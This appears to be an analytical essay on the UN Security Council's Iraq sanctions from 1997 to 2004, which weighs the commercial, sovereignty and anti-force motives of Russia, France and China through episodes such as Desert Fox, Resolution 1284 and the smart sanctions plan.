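President Clinton's best-known remark on the sanctions is more ambiguous than people usually make it. In November 1997, after Iraq had barred the American inspectors, he told reporters that Saddam Hussein had just ensured that the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts" (*Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico*, 1997). Critics tend to quote only that phrase, but in the same answer Clinton said that the United States could never agree to change the sanctions "as long as he's out of compliance". Two days earlier, he had said that they would stay until Iraq cooperated, which left it "one simple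 way out of the box" (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1997). His spokesman, in a briefing published by the American Presidency Project, said that the sanctions would remain until Iraq complied and that nothing in Saddam Hussein's behaviour suggested he intended to.

So compliance was still the formal condition, but the administration predicted that Iraq would never meet it. The distinction must have reassured Baghdad little, because Washington could also block relief through the reverse veto. A week before Clinton's remark, Tariq Aziz complained that Washington would not lift the sanctions unless Iraq changed its leaders, in a statement collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group.

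In October 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which declared that American policy should be "to support efforts to remove the regime headed by Saddam Hussein". The act allowed the president to give Iraqi opposition groups up to $97 million in military aid but did not require him to remove the regime. Clinton promised in his signing statement to support the opposition in ways consistent with the existing policy of disarmament and sanctions (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998). The Cato Institute's *Imperial Overreach*, which opposed the policy, describes his administration as unenthusiastic about carrying out the act. But that November the administration announced that it would go beyond containment and promote a change of regime, according to the Congressional Digest's *Disarming Iraq* (2002).

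### The reply that Iraq was not complying

American and British officials answered that nobody could know whether compliance would bring relief, because Iraq had never complied. Britain's ambassador, John Weston, told the Council in March 1998 that if Iraq met its obligations, the way would be open to lift the sanctions. This was more generous than what Albright had said a year earlier.

Iraq told inspectors in 1991 that its biological weapons research was purely defensive, and admitted to an offensive programme only in July 1995. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected, and the inspectors learned that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Agnew also writes that Saddam Hussein reportedly told his advisers "We will fool them and we will bribe them", referring to UNSCOM, and said it would all be over in a few months. If he did say this, he cheated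 at first because he expected the sanctions to end soon, not because he had given up hope of relief. The incentive argument therefore explains Iraq's early deception poorly, but it better explains Iraq's conduct in 1997 and 1998, when Iraqi officials cited American policy as a reason for refusing to cooperate.

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of them in 1991 and could not or would not account for the destruction. Washington and London were right that Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, but wrong about what weapons it still had.

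By the same formula, France and Russia also reduced the pressure on Iraq to comply, which Washington had weakened by making compliance less rewarding. The chance of relief without compliance, q, depended on whether the countries enforcing the sanctions stayed united. Writing for MERIP, Marc Lynch describes how Iraq constantly looked for divisions in the coalition. Every public split that Paris and Moscow caused made defiance more rewarding and gave Iraq another reason to hold out.

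The three governments' opposition began nearly three years after Bush's remark and three years before Albright's speech, so the speech cannot have started it. Lynch writes that the differences sharpened in 1997, once American officials publicly tied the end of sanctions to a change of regime. That account fits the sequence of events, and it implies that American policy did more to deepen the split than to cause it.

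### From Annan's agreement to Desert Fox

In early 1998 Iraq again obstructed inspections, objecting to the number of Americans and Britons on the teams and refusing entry to Saddam Hussein's palaces. The United States built up a force of about 30,000 soldiers in the Gulf. In February Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement with Aziz.

Iraq agreed to open eight "presidential sites" to inspectors. The sites covered 31.5 square kilometres and consisted largely of guesthouses, villas and artificial lakes. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. Agnew considers the agreement a victory for Iraq that restricted the inspectors. He overstates Iraq's gain, because the agreement added escorts and procedures but no exemptions, and it let inspectors into places that Iraq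 had closed to them.

On 2 March the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 1154 and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it violated the agreement. The members disagreed about what the warning meant. Clinton had already claimed that a violation would give the United States a "unilateral right to respond", in remarks compiled by the Washington Institute. France, Russia and China insisted that any further action needed a new Council decision. Japan, which had sponsored the text with Britain, said it did not address the automatic use of force, and Brazil's ambassador said the sponsors had assured members that they did not intend to imply it. Qin voted in favour but said China still had misgivings about "possible abuse".

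Washington also made clear that it would block any easing of the sanctions even if Iraq kept to the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. A State Department spokesman said Iraq first had to comply with all relevant resolutions, including the demand to account for some 600 missing Kuwaitis. In fairness, letting inspectors into palaces was only one step towards disarmament, and nobody had promised to lift the oil embargo in return.

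Iraq froze its cooperation with UNSCOM in August and ended it altogether on 31 October. French and Russian officials were bewildered, according to MERIP, because the Council had been moving towards their position. It had offered Iraq a comprehensive review of its disarmament once cooperation resumed. On 5 November the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1205, which condemned Iraq's decision. Iraq gave in nine days later, just as the United States was about to attack, and Clinton called off the strikes.

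The reprieve lasted a month. On 15 December Richard Butler, who had replaced Rolf Ekeus as head of UNSCOM, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. Iraq's ambassador objected that the report singled out five incidents from about 300 inspections. The next day, while the Council was discussing Butler's report, American and British forces began four days of air strikes, which they called Operation Desert Fox.

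Jeremy Greenstock, who had taken over as Britain's ambassador, defended the strikes on legal grounds. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990 with Resolution 678, and had stopped the war in 1991 on condition that Iraq disarm. It later found in Resolution 1205 that Iraq was in flagrant violation of that condition, and he argued that this finding had "implicitly revived" the 1990 authorisation.

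Opponents replied that the ceasefire was the Council's, so only the Council could decide that it no longer held. They had the better case. Kenya had voted for Resolution 1205 after stating on the record that nothing in it allowed action without the Council's clear authority, and other members had said much the same about Resolution 1154. The United States and Britain won those votes partly because members believed the texts did not authorise force, then cited the same texts to justify using force.

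China's warning in March had thus come true within nine months, which makes it harder to dismiss as a pretext. Governments with no veto and less at stake in Iraq made similar objections, too. Costa Rica rejected the "unilateral use of force", Kenya called for an immediate end to the strikes, and Brazil insisted that the Council alone could authorise such action. A country plainly didn't need Iraqi oil contracts to dislike Desert Fox. (Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, supported the strikes.)

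France, Russia and China reacted quite differently. Qin condemned the attack and spoke of "power politics". President Boris Yeltsin called it a "gross violation" of the UN Charter in a statement attached to Lavrov's *Letter Dated 17 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), and Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. Dejammet read out a short communiqué in which France deplored the chain of events that had led to the strikes and regretted that Iraq's leaders had not cooperated, but he did not call the attack illegal.

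### The inspectors and American intelligence

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In November 1997 Aziz said that the "end user" of UNSCOM's work was the Pentagon or the CIA, as Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Bars U.S. Inspectors from Taking Part in UNSCOM* (1997) reported. The charge was easy to dismiss because it came from a government that had hidden weapons for years.

In January 1999, three weeks after Desert Fox, American newspapers reported that it was partly true. UNSCOM had secretly listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to find out how they hid weapons, and the United States had helped run the operation and received what it collected. In March The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden their own listening devices in UNSCOM's remote monitoring equipment and spied on the Iraqi military for years, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

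Officials in Washington said they had helped UNSCOM do its job. The inspectors needed the help, because Iraq was deceiving them and only governments had the equipment to intercept its communications. But the units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help inspectors find documents or help bombers find him. This was a serious problem for a government that accepted inspections but not regime change. Desert Fox made it worse, because the targets included those security units.

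The Council asked Brazil's Celso Amorim to lead a panel on how to restart inspections, separate from his humanitarian panel. Agnew recounts that in March 1999 the inspections panel recommended that governments give intelligence to inspectors but get none back. The reports of spying came too late to explain anyone's reaction to Desert Fox, but they made it much easier to argue that inspections had served American purposes. Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002.

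### France leaves the no-fly patrols

For most of the 1990s France helped to police Iraqi airspace. After the Gulf War the United States, Britain and France banned Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country to protect the Kurds, and in August 1992 they added a second no-fly zone in the south, where the government was attacking the Shia population. No Council resolution expressly authorised either zone. France's years of enforcing them count against the view that it always insisted on respect for Iraq's sovereignty and on clear Council authority.

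France withdrew from the patrols in stages. In September 1996, after Iraqi troops attacked the Kurdish city of Irbil, the United States fired missiles at targets in southern Iraq and extended the southern zone to the suburbs of Baghdad. France criticised the strikes and refused to patrol the added area. At the end of the year it left the northern patrols, saying the operation no longer had a humanitarian purpose. It stopped flying in the south after Desert Fox.

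These dates fit the narrow version of the unilateral-force explanation well. France left as the patrols changed from protecting civilians to punishing and containing the Iraqi government, and an American attack directly prompted its exit from the south. A commercial motive is possible too, because Iraq began to sell oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme in December 1996, the month France left the north. But that motive doesn't explain why France kept patrolling the original southern zone for two more years, while Iraq was allocating oil to its friends.

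### The war over Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO, the American-led alliance, began to bomb Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The Council had not authorised the war, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution to authorise it. France contributed about a hundred aircraft. When Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, only China and Namibia voted with Russia, and France was among the twelve members that voted against.

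France objected to unauthorised force against Iraq, then used it against Yugoslavia three months later. President Jacques Chirac had already said in October 1998 that military action needed a Council decision but that a humanitarian emergency could justify an exception. That position is coherent, and it means that France treated Council authority as a strong presumption rather than an absolute rule.

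Kosovo also counts against the idea that France wanted to weaken American power as such, since France sent its air force to fight in an American-led war there. France had more say in that war than in Desert Fox. NATO made its decisions jointly, France had co-hosted the peace talks that preceded the bombing, and Chirac objected to particular targets. Perhaps French leaders minded American force less when they helped direct it.

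The commercial explanation can account for the contrast equally well. Iraq had promised France oil fields, and France had nothing comparable at stake in Yugoslavia, so a government that cared only about contracts could have opposed one war and joined the other. The Kosovo comparison shows that France did not always apply the rule on force. It doesn't show whether France applied the rule to Iraq because of oil, its exclusion from the decision, or a real difference between the two emergencies.

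For Russia and China, Kosovo is stronger evidence of motives other than money. Neither had much trade at stake in Yugoslavia, yet both opposed the war at least as strongly as they had opposed Desert Fox. But their concern for sovereignty was partly self-interested, since both governments faced separatists at home and did not want a precedent for foreign intervention. Russia also disliked NATO's expansion towards its borders and had close historical ties to Serbia.

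### Sanctions on other countries

A government that rejected sanctions on principle should have resisted them elsewhere. The votes from the 1990s differ sharply by country:

| Sanctions | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya: flights and arms (1992) | For | For | Abstained |
| Yugoslavia: trade embargo (1992) | For | For | Abstained |
| Yugoslavia: tighter embargo (1993) | For | Abstained | Abstained |
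| Haiti: near-total trade embargo (1994) | For | For | For |
| Sudan: diplomatic restrictions (1996) | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Sierra Leone: oil, arms and travel (1997) | For | For | For |
| Yugoslavia: arms embargo over Kosovo (1998) | For | For | Abstained |
| Taliban in Afghanistan: flights and funds (1999) | For | For | For |

Security Council speeches support the same conclusion. Peez and Scherzinger (2025), in *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, used a language model to classify more than 6,000 speeches and checked the results against expert interviews. They describe careful Russian support for UN sanctions in the 1990s, "begrudging tolerance" from China and steady support from France.

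China's record fits the sovereignty explanation best. It abstained on five of these eight measures, including some against countries where it had little to gain, and called Kosovo an internal Yugoslav matter. Its position on Iraq looks like its usual policy, which can be explained without a special motive such as an oil field. But China vetoed none of these sanctions. Its objection was broad and fairly weak, and it gave way easily when a country's neighbours or its ousted government asked for sanctions, as in Sierra Leone and Haiti.

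Russia is different, because it voted for the 1998 arms embargo over Kosovo and then opposed the war. It accepted sanctions on a friendly country while rejecting force against it, so a general dislike of outside control explains little about its opposition to the Iraqi embargo. Something about Iraq itself must have mattered, and the obvious candidates are the debt and oil contracts, the length of the embargo and the American bombing. Kosovo supports the bombing explanation, since Russia opposed Washington over force there even without money at stake. It does not show that Russia would have threatened to veto smart sanctions in 2001 if Iraq had owed it nothing.

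France had no general objection to sanctions. It voted for all eight measures, and it had helped to sponsor the sanctions on Libya, whose agents it suspected of blowing up a French airliner in 1989. Kosovo had shown that it had no absolute objection to unauthorised force either. In Iraq, it disliked an embargo that had no end in sight and was run increasingly for an American purpose that the Council had never adopted. France tried to apply part of that lesson elsewhere by joining other members in arguing for time limits on new sanctions. In May 2000 the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea that would expire after twelve months unless it voted to renew it.

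## Decisions on which the explanations disagree

Six episodes between 1999 and 2004 help to distinguish the four explanations, because governments with different motives should have acted differently. In three of them, the Security Council considered changing or ending the sanctions in ways that would suit some motives and not others. In the other three, a government largely lost a market, an oil field or a debt it was owed, and should have changed course if that had been its motive.

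### Resolution 1284, December 1999

On 17 December 1999, a year after Operation Desert Fox, the Security Council tried to get inspectors back into Iraq with Resolution 1284. Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

The resolution let Iraq sell unlimited oil through the UN escrow account. It also required the 661 Committee to draw up lists of food, medicine and basic medical, farming and school equipment that suppliers could ship without its approval. Removing the limit was a real concession by then, because oil prices had recovered. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq by One Week* (1999) notes that in October the Council had let Iraq sell $3.04 billion of oil on top of the usual $5.26 billion.

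The way out of the sanctions was much longer. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), sets out these steps:

1. Inspectors from a new body, UNMOVIC, return to Iraq. Within 60 days of starting work, they and the IAEA draw up the disarmament tasks that Iraq still has to complete.
2. UNMOVIC and the IAEA report that their monitoring system is fully operational.
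3. Iraq cooperates "in all respects" for 120 days.
4. The Council agrees on financial controls, then suspends the bans on civilian trade for 120 days.
5. The Council renews the suspension every 120 days. If either chief inspector reports that Iraq has stopped cooperating, the bans return on the fifth working day unless the Council decides otherwise.

The last two steps needed the Council's agreement, so the United States or Britain could block them. Even if Iraq got a suspension, the United States could end it after four months by vetoing the renewal.

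A government that cared mainly about civilians should have voted for this resolution, as should one that cared mainly about current trade, since the Oil-for-Food Programme would grow. A creditor or a country waiting to develop oil fields had less reason to support it, because the UN kept the oil money and the resolution only ordered a study of how foreign companies might invest. A government that objected to open-ended control would have wanted a fixed end to the sanctions, and one that feared American bombing would have wanted a text that ruled out force.

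Sergei Lavrov's speech for Russia combined the last two objections. He said that the wording on lifting sanctions was vague so that the sponsors could delay it endlessly, and that Russia would not feel obliged to go along with the use of force to carry out the resolution. In the autumn of 2002, according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of his speech, he was still complaining to the Council that the "extremely ambiguous criteria" let individual members keep the embargo indefinitely.

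The complaint was fair, because the permanent members had negotiated the text for months and still disagreed about what Iraq had to do. Just before the vote, France's Alain Dejammet said that his government understood the text to require only progress on the listed tasks for the sanctions to be suspended. Just after the vote, the American representative, Peter Burleigh, said that if Iraq fulfilled its key remaining obligations, the Council could decide whether to suspend them.

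But the sponsors had also made many concessions, and Lavrov acknowledged some of them. One was a reference to "progress" on the disarmament tasks instead of "full" completion. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, who also chaired the 661 Committee, doubted that every member was ready to vote in favour once it got what it wanted, or had any interest in backing a text that Baghdad disliked. He said that so many concessions had rarely been "so unrewarded". China's Qin Huasun asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of sanctions ending. Van Walsum replied that the existing resolutions had always shown how they could end.

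France's behaviour supports van Walsum's suspicion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Security Council Approves Contentious Resolution on Iraq, Barely…* reports that France had apparently agreed to back the draft and changed its position at the last minute. If so, France probably found the text acceptable, or nearly so. It may have changed its position to keep Baghdad's goodwill, commercial or otherwise, or to avoid breaking with Russia and China.

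The abstentions are only weak evidence against humanitarian motives, because the resolution had enough votes to pass and Iraqi civilians would get the relief anyway. A few weeks earlier, Russia had itself proposed removing the limit on oil sales, in a draft about humanitarian relief. The three governments refused to endorse the terms for suspending and lifting the sanctions. China wanted the suspension to follow automatically once inspectors reported that Iraq was cooperating, and Malaysia, which had no veto for Iraq to court, also complained that the text set no timeframe for lifting the sanctions. These objections fit the sovereignty explanation, but they also fit the commercial explanation if the commercial interest was in old debts or oil fields.

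### The smart sanctions plan

By 2001 many of Iraq's neighbours had stopped enforcing the sanctions properly. The Congressional Research Service (2004) describes a "pronounced relaxation" of enforcement in the region, and even open defiance, as sympathy for ordinary Iraqis grew. George W. Bush's new administration responded with a plan for "smart sanctions", which Britain drafted. The plan would let exporters sell Iraq any civilian goods without approval, except those on a Goods Review List. The UN would keep control of Iraq's oil revenue through the escrow system and try to extend that system to the oil Iraq was smuggling through Jordan, Syria and Turkey.

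On 1 June all fifteen members endorsed the idea in principle and gave themselves a month to settle the details.

A government with humanitarian motives should have welcomed this plan. A government that objected to open-ended control should have disliked it, because it made the sanctions easier to live with and set no date for ending them. A country waiting to develop oil fields would have objected that the draft did not allow foreign investment. A country protecting its current trade would have gained from fewer holds on its exports, but Iraq hated the plan and could punish any country that voted for it.

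Russia blocked the plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Blocks Iraq Resolution, Offers Own Draft* reports that in late June Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov wrote to the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, that the plan was "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests". The next day Lukoil and two other Russian oil companies signed an appeal to President Vladimir Putin, warning that the plan would force Russian firms out of Iraq. On 26 June Lavrov told the Council that the plan froze the existing situation, ignored investment and lacked Iraq's consent. He also cited the damage to "legitimate trade and economic interests", including Russia's, according to the United Nations summary of his speech.

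Lavrov offered his own draft, under which inspectors would have 60 days after resuming work to list exactly what Iraq still had to do, and some of the escrow money would go to the Iraqi government. The proposal addressed the objection to open-ended control, but it would also have given money to a government that owed Russia about $8 billion.

France's new ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, welcomed the American proposals to improve the relief programme, but said that freer trade alone would not revive Iraq's economy and asked for foreign investment as well. China's Wang Yingfan also wanted investment, and an end to the bombing and the no-fly zones. On 29 June the American representative announced that both governments had since accepted the review list, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime*. Russia was the only permanent member that had not.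 On 3 July Britain and the United States gave up on the changes for the time being, and the Council extended the old programme for five months.

Wagner's *Security Council Moves Closer To Adopting Iraqi 'Smart Sanctions'* reports that an American official later said France and China had accepted the list only because they could "hide behind a Russian veto". That may be true of June, but it doesn't explain why both governments supported the list more strongly in November, when their support left Russia isolated.

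### Sawers and Greenstock on Russia's motive

Two senior British officials gave the Iraq Inquiry different explanations for Russia's opposition in 2009. Jeremy Greenstock, who had negotiated with Lavrov as Britain's ambassador to the UN, said that Russia would not extend the sanctions without "stepping stones" showing how Iraq could get out of them. John Sawers, who had been Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser, said that the real reason was Russia's commercial position. He said that senior Russians had been fairly open about this, and that British officials understood that Iraq had threatened to cut off all of Russia's contracts if it agreed to the plan.

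Evidence from 2001 supports much of what Sawers said. Ivanov's letter raised the commercial objection, and Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said that week that Baghdad would favour Russian firms in return for Russia's opposition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Nixes British-U.S. “Smart Sanctions” Plan* reports that Russian companies were exporting nearly 40 percent of the oil sold under the programme. Vladimir Zhirinovsky led a group of Russian lawmakers and businessmen to Baghdad just before the July vote. Officials there reportedly confirmed that Iraq, which had stopped exporting oil in protest, would resume only if the British plan failed.

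Evidence from 2001 also supports Greenstock's account. On 7 June, more than two weeks before Ivanov's letter, Lavrov told reporters that the aim was to suspend the sanctions and that Resolution 1284 "leaves things unsolved" (Leopold, 2001, for Reuters). Russia had made the same complaint in 1999, when no one had threatened its contracts over smart sanctions. *Russians Oppose 'Smart Sanctions'* (Traynor, 2001) reports that the Russian foreign ministry also tied the smart sanctions plan to American and British bombing.

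The two accounts are compatible, and a Russian official could honestly have given Greenstock one reason and Sawers the other. A plan that might prolong the sanctions for years was bad for Russian companies with oil fields to develop, even if Iraq never carried out its threat.

Whatever Russia's motive, the episode weakened the coalition. Carne Ross, a British diplomat who had worked on Iraq at the UN, told the inquiry that Russia's refusal made the Americans more suspicious of the Council. It strengthened the case of officials in Washington who already thought the UN was useless, because Russia had obstructed the Americans even when they were trying to ease the sanctions.

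### Why Resolution 1409 passed unanimously

Russia gave way in two stages. On 29 November 2001 it voted with the rest of the Council to adopt the Goods Review List the following May, subject to refinements. On 14 May 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1409, which put the list into effect. China, France and Russia were among the resolution's sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002).

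A UN official told Wagner that the November list was largely similar to the one Russia had rejected in June, and concluded that Russia's real concern had been its trade with Iraq. The similarity is not enough to support that conclusion, because Lavrov had objected to much more than the list. But Russia did not get the steps toward ending the sanctions that it wanted either. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001) shows that the November resolution only promised "any clarification necessary" of Resolution 1284. Lavrov complained a year later that the Council had never followed up on this promise. If the lack of these steps had been enough by itself to make Russia block the plan in 2001, Russia should have kept blocking it in 2002.

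Russia stopped opposing the list partly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which brought Moscow and Washington closer together and made Iraq's weapons seem more urgent. French and Chinese support also left Russia alone in opposing the list.

The plan had improved for Russian business too. The sponsors had dropped the proposals to control Iraq's smuggled oil that had made the plan especially unwelcome in Baghdad. Under the new rules, UN experts had ten working days to check a contract, and if they raised no objection it went ahead. Only goods on the list went to the 661 Committee, which also had ten working days. A single government could no longer hold up a shipment of ordinary pumps for years. The resolution also let exporters resubmit contracts already on hold that included goods on older weapons-related lists, and it sent the other held contracts through the new procedure.

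Washington had used such contracts to win support before. Colum Lynch, who had seen UN documents, reported in *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of U.S. Policy on Iraq* (2001) that it released more than $80 million of blocked Chinese deals in June 2001 while it was seeking China's vote. The deals included $28 million of mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, which the Pentagon had accused of helping to upgrade Iraq's air defences. An American official said the release "wasn't a quid pro quo" (quoted in the copy of the article that Hamre, 2001, posted to an anti-sanctions mailing list), but the timing makes that hard to believe.

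The contracts still do not fully explain why China accepted the list. Al Bawaba's *Chinese to revive Iraqi communications network* reports that an official Iraqi newspaper hinted that Baghdad might not honour those same contracts if China backed the plan, yet China backed the list. It may have expected Russia to block the plan, or not taken the threat seriously, but a government that cared only about the $80 million would have had reason to hesitate.

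It is less certain that Washington released Russian contracts before Moscow agreed. In late March, about six weeks before the vote, Peter Baker (2002) reported in *US and Russia* that the two governments had reached an agreement. Russia could expect Resolution 1409 to free many of its exporters' contracts, so it had a commercial reason to vote for the plan whether or not Washington released any separately.

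### A worked update on Russia's veto threat

The method of likelihood ratios can show how far this evidence should move someone who starts undecided. Consider three accounts of why Russia blocked smart sanctions in 2001:

- **Contracts:** fear for its contracts was enough to make Russia block the plan, and the lack of a way out was not.
- **Way out:** the lack of a way out was enough, and fear for the contracts was not.
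- **Both:** either would have been enough alone.

Suppose each account starts with a probability of one third. The table gives invented but reasonable probabilities of finding each piece of evidence if the account at the top of the column is right.

| Evidence | Contracts | Way out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov's letter and private Russian remarks blame the threat to trade | 60% | 20% | 50% |
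| Lavrov keeps asking for clear steps out of the sanctions | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Russia accepts a similar plan by May 2002 without getting those steps | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| All three (multiplied) | 24% | 4.75% | 9.5% |
| **Probability after the update** | **63%** | **12%** | **25%** |

The last row divides each product by the sum of all three, 38.25 percent. Ivanov's letter and Sawers's testimony count as one piece of evidence because both go back to a small group of Russian officials who could have agreed on what to say. Lavrov's speeches barely affect the result because they are likely under all three accounts. The third row gives "both" the lowest figure because, under that account, Washington would have had to overcome two objections, each strong enough to block the plan.

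The probability that the contracts would have been enough on their own is the sum of the first and third columns, which rises from 67 percent to 88 percent. The probability that the lack of a way out would have been enough on its own falls from 67 percent to 37 percent.

A sceptic could object that a foreign minister might mention trade whatever his motive, and that Russia would have given way after 11 September in any case. If she therefore changes the first row to 60, 40 and 60 percent, and the third to 50, 40 and 35, the probability that the contracts would have been enough is still 74 percent, but the figure for the way out rises to 59. So the evidence fairly robustly supports the claim that commercial interests could have produced the veto threat by themselves, but gives much weaker support to the claim that Russia would have let the plan pass without them.

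The calculation also leaves out other possible motives. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Moscow was holding out for easier terms on its own foreign debt. If that was the main reason, all three accounts are wrong.

### French oil buyers leave the market

After Iraq began demanding secret surcharges in late 2000, the largest French oil companies stopped buying from it directly. If their purchases had driven French policy, we would expect France to have lost interest in helping Iraq. If France was instead waiting for Total to gain access to Iraqi oil fields, or objected to an endless embargo, we would expect its policy to have stayed the same.

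French policy became less friendly to Baghdad at about this time. Levitte called for the inspectors' return and described Resolution 1284, on which France had abstained, as an improvement. France then accepted the review list and sponsored Resolution 1409. Someone who thinks trade explains French policy could cite the timing as evidence.

But France's policy may have changed first. The Jamestown Foundation reported in July 2001 that French companies' income from Iraq had fallen sharply over the past year as Paris took a less accommodating line, and described this as a warning to Moscow. If Iraq was punishing France, France was accepting a commercial loss for the sake of its policy. Reports that France had almost supported Resolution 1284 also date from December 1999, well before the surcharges.

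France did not give up its main demands either. Levitte still wanted foreign investment in Iraq, and France threatened to veto the war in 2003, although its largest oil companies had not bought directly from Iraq for more than two years. Its oil purchases at the time therefore explain little about French policy. The promised oil fields could still have mattered, since France kept asking for the kind of investment that Total needed.

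### Lukoil loses its oil field

In December 2002 Iraq cancelled Lukoil's contract to develop part of West Qurna. The Iraqi government said the company had not done the work it had promised, while others suspected a punishment for Lukoil's efforts to secure the field under a future Iraqi government. If Russia had been protecting this contract, it now had much less reason to oppose the United States. It even had a reason to switch sides, because the Americans were offering to honour Russian oil contracts after a change of regime.

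Moscow did not switch its position. The United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods* (2002) reports that Russia abstained on 30 December from a vote on changes to the review list's entries for biological, chemical and missile-related goods. In March 2003 Russia threatened to veto a resolution authorising war.

So the Lukoil contract was not the main reason Russia still opposed Washington by then. The wider commercial explanation could still be right, because two other Russian companies still had contracts to drill in Iraq, and Lukoil insisted that its own was still valid. Russian leaders may also have expected Baghdad to reverse its decision, or doubted the American promise. By March the Council was arguing about an invasion, which Russia had other reasons to oppose.

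### Ending the sanctions under American occupation

In April 2003, days after American troops took Baghdad, President Bush asked the UN to lift the sanctions. France and Russia hesitated, though they had been trying to loosen them for nine years. According to press summaries collected by Global Policy Forum, Russia said the sanctions should stay until it was certain that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and there were also fears that lifting them would give the United States full control of Iraq's oil. The two sides had almost swapped positions, since Washington had spent years demanding proof that Iraq had disarmed and now wanted to lift the sanctions without it.

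After the invasion, we would expect a government concerned mainly with Iraqi civilians to agree at once to end the sanctions, and one with contracts to use its vote to bargain to protect them. Governments that objected to American force or to outside control of Iraq also had reasons to delay, because ending the sanctions would let an occupying army sell the country's oil and might look like approval of the invasion.

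France soon suggested suspending the civilian sanctions immediately without formally ending them. This would have given Iraqis relief while keeping some of the Council's power over the occupation. Russia's insistence on inspections is harder to explain as concern for civilians. It followed paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, which tied the end of the oil embargo to disarmament, but in the 1990s Russia had been much more willing to accept that Iraq was nearly disarmed.

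The Council settled the matter on 22 May with Resolution 1483. Fourteen members voted for it and Syria stayed away. The resolution ended all trade and financial sanctions except those on arms and gave the UN six months to wind up the Oil-for-Food Programme. Oil revenue would go into a Development Fund for Iraq, which the United States and Britain would spend as occupying powers, subject to outside audit. During the six months, suppliers, many of them Russian or French, could deliver on contracts they had already signed.

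The delay counts against the idea that Russia had mainly wanted to help civilians, and slightly against the same idea about France. It is much less useful for telling commercial motives from distrust of American power, because the occupation both threatened the contracts and extended that power. Both governments gave in after about five weeks. They had won little control over the oil money, and a veto would have left the embargo on a country that Saddam Hussein no longer ruled.

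### The debt write-off

If Russia had opposed the sanctions for years to recover its loans, it should have fought hard to collect them once Iraq could sell its oil freely. At first it seemed ready to. In December 2003 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said Russia was not planning any write-off because "Iraq is not a poor country", and asked whether anyone had written off Russia's debts when the Soviet Union fell apart (PBS, 2003). That same week the Pentagon had barred firms from countries outside its coalition from competing for $18.6 billion of American-funded reconstruction contracts, which gave Moscow little reason to forgive the debt.

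In November 2004 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that includes Russia and France, agreed to cancel 80 percent of what Iraq owed its members, in three stages. In 2008 Russia wrote off most of what Iraq owed it.

The write-off shows that by 2004 Russia valued other things more than full repayment, but it is weak evidence that debt didn't motivate Russia in the 1990s. In 1998 the Russian government was so short of money that it defaulted on its own bonds, and $8 billion would have made a great difference. By 2004 high oil prices had filled its treasury, and it could afford to trade an old loan for goodwill in Washington and Baghdad. A creditor can also fight hard for a debt and still accept a fifth of it to avoid years of waiting.

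### Verdicts on Russia, France and China

The percentages below are judgements about each government's opposition to the sanctions, not to the 2003 war. They are based on the earlier evidence as well as these six episodes.

**Russia.** Commercial interests very probably (about 90 percent) made Russia oppose the sanctions more than it otherwise would have. They were probably (about 80 percent) enough alone to make it threaten to veto smart sanctions. The chance that Russia would have let that plan pass without them is about even, because it had been asking for a clear path to lifting the sanctions since before Iraq threatened Russian contracts. Commercial interests do not explain its anger at Desert Fox or its opposition to the war in Kosovo. Humanitarian concern was probably its weakest motive, since Russia blocked a plan to ease civilian imports and then hesitated to end the embargo in 2003.

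**France.** France would probably (about 70 percent) have opposed the oil embargo without any contracts. It objected mainly that the embargo had no end in sight and increasingly served an American aim, and it also wanted a stable Iraq and influence in the region. The promised oil fields probably (about 65 percent) strengthened that opposition. Current oil purchases probably (about 80 percent) mattered little, as France's conduct after 2000 suggests. Humanitarian concern is hardest to judge in France's case. It fits France's acceptance of smart sanctions and its 2003 offer to suspend the sanctions, but not its refusal to endorse Resolution 1284 if the reports of a last-minute change are right.

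**China.** China's opposition came mainly from its general dislike of sanctions and outside control (about 75 percent). It would probably have voted much the same way even if Iraq had offered it no oil field. But China did not hold this view strongly enough to give up much for it, and Washington probably helped win its support for the review list by releasing contracts in June 2001. That release is better evidence of what could change China's vote than of why it opposed the sanctions.

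## What each explanation predicts for a coalition against an AI program

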